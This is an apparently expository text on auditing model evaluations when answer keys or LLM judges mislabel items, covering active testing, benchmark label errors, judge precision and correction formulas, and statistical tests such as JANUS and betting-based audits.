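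Procedures that recheck only reported errors cannot recover errors that the first label hid. In the example with 298 items, the first label hides 9 real errors, and those items never get a second label. To look for them, the auditor would have to get a second label for all 196 items without a reported error. That would uncover about 8 of the hidden errors but create about 19 new false reports. It would take 24 labels to recover each error, compared with about 4 to find each error by labelling new items from the same list.

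An auditor who only wants to find more errors should therefore move on to new items. But if the auditor must establish that the model does not miss threats, finding errors elsewhere does not make up for those hidden by wrong labels, so the auditor has to pay for second labels on comments where the oracle and the model agreed.

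## Wrong reference labels and imperfect judges in tests of language models

In tests of language models, the oracle is often the answer key of a benchmark (a published set of test questions with reference answers) or a judge, which is a second language model that marks the first one's answers. Querying either one again does little to correct a wrong label, because the answer key always gives the same answer and a judge that marks an answer wrongly once will often do so again.

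### Active testing and its failure on film reviews

To estimate a model's average performance, an auditor would normally label a random sample. Active testing is meant to give a more accurate estimate from the same number of labels by favouring items on which the model probably does badly. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used it to estimate a model's average loss. The loss on an item is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the reference label. The loss is 0.01 if p is 99% and 4.6 if p is 1%.

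The method has to choose items before their labels are known, so a second model, the surrogate, estimates the probability of each label. Suppose the audited model assigns a 90% probability to a comment being harmless. Its loss is 0.11 if the label is "harmless" and 2.30 if it is "abusive". If the surrogate also assigns 90% to "harmless", the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30, or 0.33. If the surrogate assigns 50% to each label, the expected loss is 1.20. The method draws items at random, with probabilities proportional to their expected losses, so it favours items on which the two models disagree or are both uncertain.

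A plain average over such a selection would make the model look worse than it is. Active testing corrects this by giving less weight to items that it was more likely to select. With a single label from a pool of N items, the weight is 1/(Na), where a is the probability of selecting that item. Take ten comments, one with a loss of 4 and nine with a loss of 0.1, so that the true average is 0.49:

| | Selection probability | Weight | Loss × weight |
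|---|---|---|---|
| The hard comment | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Each easy comment | 1/18 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

Half the time the estimate is 0.80 and half the time it is 0.18, which averages 0.49. Drawing a comment uniformly would give the same average, but each estimate would be either 0.1 or 4. When the method draws M items without replacement, the weight of the m-th is

1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)a) − 1]

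These weights remove the bias from the selection, but not any bias in the labels. On average, the estimate equals the loss measured against the oracle's labels, including the wrong ones.

In the main comparison, Berrada and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2, a model family from 2023, on four text-classification tasks. With budgets of up to 400 labels, the median error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random selection. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even when the tested model had 70 billion. The surrogate learned each task from a few examples in its prompt and then stayed fixed, so wrong labels collected later could not redirect the search.

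In one combination, the 70-billion-parameter model did badly as the surrogate in a test of itself on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. In the pool of 10,000 sentences, 45 had a loss above 5, meaning the model gave the reference label a probability below 0.7%. The researchers found that 75% of these labels were wrong, as were 67% of the labels on the 136 sentences with a loss above 3. Removing the 45 sentences reduced the problem, and removing all 136 solved it. The smaller surrogate had worked in the same setting without any sentences being removed.

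The selection rule may explain the failure. If the model assigns its prediction a probability of 99.5% and also serves as the surrogate, the expected loss is 0.03, compared with 0.69 for a sentence on which it is undecided. The method therefore draws the confident prediction rarely, but gives it about 22 times the weight of the undecided one when it does. If the label is wrong, this weight multiplies a loss of 5.3, and one draw can spoil the estimate. A smaller surrogate that is 90% sure would put the expected loss of the same sentence at 0.53, so the method would draw it more often and give it less weight. The wrong labels among the 136 sentences made up less than 1% of all labels in the pool, but they were enough to cause the failure.

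For an auditor looking for errors, this filter has the same drawback as deleting the labels that Shafir and colleagues' filter flags. About a third of the 136 sentences had acceptable labels, so removing all 136 also removes real errors that the model made with confidence.

Another way to use confidence is to divide the pool into bands of similar confidence, sample at random within each band, and weight the results by band size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated this for the model GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of exam questions. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when each band received labels in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when all bands received the same number. Simple random sampling would give about 2.8 points, so proportional allocation helped only a little. The weights again correct for the selection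 but not for mistakes in the answer key.

### Why the most surprising errors are often wrong labels

The earlier formula for false and true reports showed that better models are harder to audit, and the SST-2 result suggests that this applies especially to their confident predictions. Suppose wrong labels contradict ten confident predictions that are right. If the model is also confidently wrong 40 times, 20% of its apparent confident errors are false. If its successor makes only five such mistakes, the share rises to 67%. As models improve, wrong labels will therefore account for a growing share of the apparent confident errors that a search finds.

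*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels that disagreed with a trained model's probabilities, and five crowd workers checked each flagged item. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were judged wrong, ranging from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for audio clips. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong on average. This is a lower limit because the workers checked only flagged labels.

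For ImageNet, the 2021 study found about 6% wrong labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports about 12% after a much more thorough relabelling. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes. With the new labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for models trained specifically for such classification and by 5% to 6% for general models that handle both images and text. One likely reason is that the specialised models learned ImageNet's labelling habits, so their answers matched its wrong labels more often.

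Northcutt and colleagues had found similar evidence in mislabelled images. Larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and did worse on the same images once the labels were corrected. Using a better model therefore doesn't always help to find wrong labels.

For language models, estimates of label errors depend heavily on who checks the labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined a test set of human preferences between pairs of AI responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of the labels it reviewed to be wrong. The number fell to 118 when at least two of three judging models had to agree, and to 38 when all three had to. On the 191 items, the tested models disagreed with the human label 73% to 83% of the time, and the benchmark counted each disagreement as a mistake. But the judges are also language models trained to give helpful answers and may share preferences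 with the tested models, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the human labels were wrong.

The answers to medical calculations depend less on personal judgment. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), five copies of an AI agent checked the 1,047 answers in a test of such calculations and flagged 279 (26.6%) as probably wrong. Physicians reviewed seven of these flags at this stage and agreed with all of them, but seven cases are too few to establish how accurate the other flags were.

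Comparing many models can make the search for wrong labels more precise. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. Of the items the resulting indicator flagged, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of those it did not flag. Among the 200 most suspicious items, the figure was 95%.

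A program can mark a correct answer wrong even when the reference answer is right. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a program initially counted "Hazell" as wrong because the answer key had "James Hazell". Correcting such cases and a mistaken reference answer raised one model's measured accuracy by four points and another's by three. It also made the models look much less overconfident, because a confident right answer counts as overconfidence when the program marks it wrong.

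Developers now use answers marked wrong to find faulty questions. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a language model whose developers reviewed every item in their Arabic benchmarks that at least one of several strong models answered incorrectly. Like any recheck limited to reported errors, this review misses wrong reference answers that hide real model errors.

Language models can do some of this checking, but they miss mistakes. In the ImageNet study by Guo, the judging models missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found. They missed almost all of the wrong labels in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them.

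### A judge that marks every response

When no answer key exists, researchers often use a judging model to decide what counts as an error. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, used one to look for rare failures. A language model's responses vary between attempts, so a prompt that gets five safe responses may still get an unsafe one later.

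The researchers collected five responses to each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety test based on regulations and policies, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them. They then trained a classifier to predict failures from an embedding of the prompt and simple features of its text. The classifier ranked the prompts with no failure so far, and each prompt's score came from a version trained only on prompts with other intents. To test the ranking, the researchers collected 150 new responses to each prompt. They did this for two small models:

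| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses judged unsafe, first 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Responses judged unsafe, later 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in the first 5 | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts with a failure in the later 150 | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| The same share in the top-ranked tenth | 40.8% | 7.1% |

The overall failure rate hardly changed, but the longer test revealed many more prompts that could produce a failure. The top-ranked tenth contained 2.5 times as many of these prompts as a random tenth for Qwen, and 1.9 times as many for Gemma. Ranking prompts by their similarity to five known failures did nearly as well, at 2.4 and 1.7 times. This supports the idea behind feedback-driven selection that failures tend to lie near other failures.

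All these counts rely on the judge. To check it, one of the researchers scored 200 responses without seeing its verdicts:

| | Judge: failure | Judge: no failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human: failure | 73 | 23 |
| Human: no failure | 17 | 87 |

The judge's precision, the share of its reported failures that the human confirmed, was 73 out of 90 (81.1%), so its false-detection share was 18.9%. Its recall, the share of the failures the human found that it also reported, was 73 out of 96 (76.0%), so it missed 24% of the real failures in the sample.

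These rates may not apply to the full experiment. The judge reported failures in 45% of the sample, but in only 7.5% of Qwen's responses and 0.63% of Gemma's. It wrongly reported 17 of the 104 acceptable responses in the sample (16%). That rate is impossible in the full runs, because the judge reported far fewer than 16% of all responses. If the sample represents reported and unreported responses fairly, and only their proportions differ, the precision would still be about 81%. But 21% of the much larger group of unreported responses would be failures the judge missed, and its recall for Qwen would be only about 24%.

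The judge's mistakes also seem to recur on particular prompts. If 18.9% of the reported failures were false, the judge would have wrongly reported a failure in about 1.4% of Qwen's responses. If those false reports were spread evenly across prompts, 88% of prompts would have at least one in 150 responses. But the judge reported a failure for only 27% of prompts, so false reports at that rate must be concentrated on some prompts.

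This matters because the same judge supplied the marks for training the classifier and for testing it. If the judge often mistakes safe answers about medicines for unsafe ones, for example, the classifier learns to rank such prompts highly, and the 150 new responses then appear to confirm the ranking. Broadwater and Broadwater acknowledge that judging errors can affect both stages. The experiment shows that the classifier can predict where the judge will report failures, but it doesn't show how many of the additional failures are real.

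A high agreement rate between judges can be misleading when failures are rare. On a second benchmark, with a safety instruction in the prompt, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge responses under two scoring rules. The verdicts agreed on 98.8% of responses, mostly because both rules passed nearly everything. The published counts imply that only about 30 of the roughly 120 responses flagged as failures under either rule were flagged under both.

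### Correcting an estimated accuracy

If the auditor knows how often an oracle makes each kind of mistake, a simple formula corrects the estimated accuracy. Choi and colleagues give it for automated judges and for people. Let r be the share of answers that the oracle marks as correct, s the share of correct answers that it accepts, and α the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If θ is the model's true accuracy, then

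r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (r − α)/(s − α)

On a benchmark of exam questions with images, GPT-5.5 as a judge accepted 84.4% of correct answers but also 40.2% of wrong ones. Suppose it marks 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (600) | 506 | 94 |
| Wrong answers (400) | 161 | 239 |

The judge accepts 667 answers, so the uncorrected accuracy is 66.7%. The formula gives (0.667 − 0.402)/(0.844 − 0.402) = 0.60, which is right.

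The correction does not change the list of errors. The auditor now knows that the model made about 400 mistakes, but the list still has 333 reports, of which 94 are false, and it doesn't show where the other 161 mistakes are. Without other information, every answer the judge rejects has the same 28% chance of being correct.

An example in *Cleaning Crowdsourced Labels Using Oracles For Supervised Learning*, by Dolatshah, Teoh and colleagues, shows the same limit with five items, labeled by crowd workers who are wrong 20% of the time. Their labels contradict the model twice, once because the model is wrong and once because a worker is, so measured accuracy is 60% although true accuracy is 80%. The formula raises the estimate only to 67%, because a correction that is right on average can still be off for a small sample. It also does not distinguish the real error from the false one.

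The measured gap between two models' accuracies is the true gap multiplied by s − α, just as it was multiplied by 1 − 2q for uniform noise with two classes. For this judge, s − α is 0.442, so two models with true accuracies of 30% and 90% would appear to have accuracies of 53% and 80%. Even if s and α are known exactly, the corrected estimate needs about five times as many judgments as the uncorrected one for the same precision.

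The auditor rarely knows s and α exactly. If the auditor estimates them from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers that an expert has checked, the corrected accuracy in the example has a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. If the expert instead checked 200 random answers and the auditor ignored the judge, the standard error would be 3.5 points. Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches for 56 pairs of judge and tested model on text questions. Using the judge reduced the number of expert labels needed in only 6 of these pairs, and in none of the pairs tested on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have required about four times as many expert labels as a direct check. When most answers are correct, a judge can be right in most of its verdicts by accepting nearly every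 answer.

The correction also assumes that s and α are the same in the calibration sample and in the audit. If the judge accepted 30% of wrong answers in the audit instead of 40.2%, the formula would give 51% instead of 60%. Auditors who use uncertainty-based selection should expect such differences, so they need to estimate s and α, as well as the noise rate, from the items they selected.

### Protection against chance

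Some recent audits use statistical tests to decide which patterns of error to report. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a procedure called JANUS, which starts with a list of yes-or-no properties, such as "the question is long", and calculates how much the error rate differs between items with and without each one. An auditor who examines dozens of properties will find some large differences by chance.

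JANUS estimates how many by creating decoys. For each decoy, it takes a property and shuffles its yes and no values among the items at random, which breaks any real link with the errors. At a given threshold, the estimated share of false findings is

(L/K) × D/R

where L is the number of real properties, K the number of decoys, and R and D the numbers of properties and decoys that pass. With 10 properties and 200 decoys, suppose 6 properties and 8 decoys show a difference of at least 25 percentage points. About 0.4 of the properties should then pass by chance, which is 7% of the six. JANUS chooses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%.

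JANUS then tests the surviving properties on a holdout, a separate part of the data that was not used to choose them. The difference there must be in the same direction and at least 10 points. Repantis and colleagues built 160 questions that required Claude Haiku 4.5 to look up codes in tables. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of which were variants of one problem: the model was wrong on 65% of the questions with a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed no patterns on samples from two public benchmarks.

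To measure false alarms, the researchers shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained. JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of the repetitions, depending on the dataset. A standard statistical correction followed by the same holdout test did so in 1.4% to 1.6%. Increasing the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 lowered JANUS's highest rate to about 4%.

The small samples also made it hard to detect real patterns. In simulations, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time, and it reached 80% of the time only for differences of about 36 to 47 points. Finding nothing on the public benchmarks therefore doesn't rule out moderate patterns. Wrong labels would make detection even harder. If the oracle graded 10% of answers incorrectly everywhere, a true difference of 36 points would be measured as 29.

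JANUS fixes the sample in advance, so it doesn't suit a search that uses earlier results to choose the next item. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents tests that stay valid however the auditor chooses the next item and whenever the auditor stops. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that the model meets a minimum accuracy in every sizeable group of inputs.

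Suppose the minimum is 80% and the auditor bets that the accuracy in some group is only 60%. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each right answer by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If the true accuracy is 80%, the average factor is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, so the auditor cannot expect to profit. The chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so reaching 20 is good evidence against the claim. Five wrong answers in a row are enough to reach it.

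Zhou and colleagues tested the method on science questions with artificially added failures and on a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. In the first test, an auditor who knew the location of the failures needed 15 to 25 labels. In the second, the system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. A feedback-driven auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement without knowing the categories in advance.

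The method also includes a test for the opposite conclusion, that the auditor's strategy does not lead to a failing group. Auditors with poor fixed strategies often reached this conclusion about models that did have failures, so a pass applies only to the search the auditor carried out.

### A bias that the holdout repeats

Both methods protect against chance but assume the oracle's verdicts are correct. JANUS applies the same scoring rule and reference answers to the holdout as to the first part of the data. This is harmless for the table lookups, where the right answer is a code and an exact comparison is appropriate. But with a scoring rule like the one that rejected "Hazell", the pattern "the answer is a person's name" could wrongly pass every test as a weakness of the model.

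In the comment audit, for example, suppose the model classifies every comment correctly, but the oracle mislabels 30% of sarcastic comments and 5% of the others. In a sample of 100 sarcastic and 100 other comments, the model appears to make 30 errors on the first group and 5 on the second, a difference of 25 percentage points. Decoys rarely show such a difference because the shuffling breaks the link between sarcasm and wrong labels. The holdout shows about 25 points again because the oracle mislabels sarcastic comments there too. A larger sample makes JANUS more likely to confirm the false pattern.

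The betting test has the same weakness. If the oracle mislabels 40% of sarcastic comments, a perfect model appears to be only 60% accurate on them. The auditor's money then grows by about 11% per label on average and reaches 20 after roughly 29 labels. If the oracle instead misreads sarcasm in the same way as the model, neither method will find the model's real weakness.

An auditor who knows that the oracle is wrong on at most 10% of any group could lower the minimum in the betting test from 80% to 70%. A model that really reaches 80% in every group would still have the 5% protection, but the auditor would find fewer real failures. The 10% limit must hold for every group the auditor might examine, not just on average.

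Auditors can also test the labels themselves. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, by Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), experts check selected labels, and a betting test gives a valid interval for the overall error rate after every check. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, the method needed a median of 603 checks to estimate the rate to within 2 percentage points, compared with 814 when it selected records at random and 4,021 with an earlier procedure. The mistakes in these records did not cancel out, so the submitted labels implied a species diversity of 8.16 on a standard index, compared with 4.94 for the corrected labels. Lin and colleagues treat the experts' labels as correct but note that experts can be wrong too.

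A much smaller check would be enough for the false sarcasm pattern. If the holdout again contains 100 comments of each kind, an expert who does not share the oracle's misreading could relabel the roughly 35 reported errors and would find that none is real.
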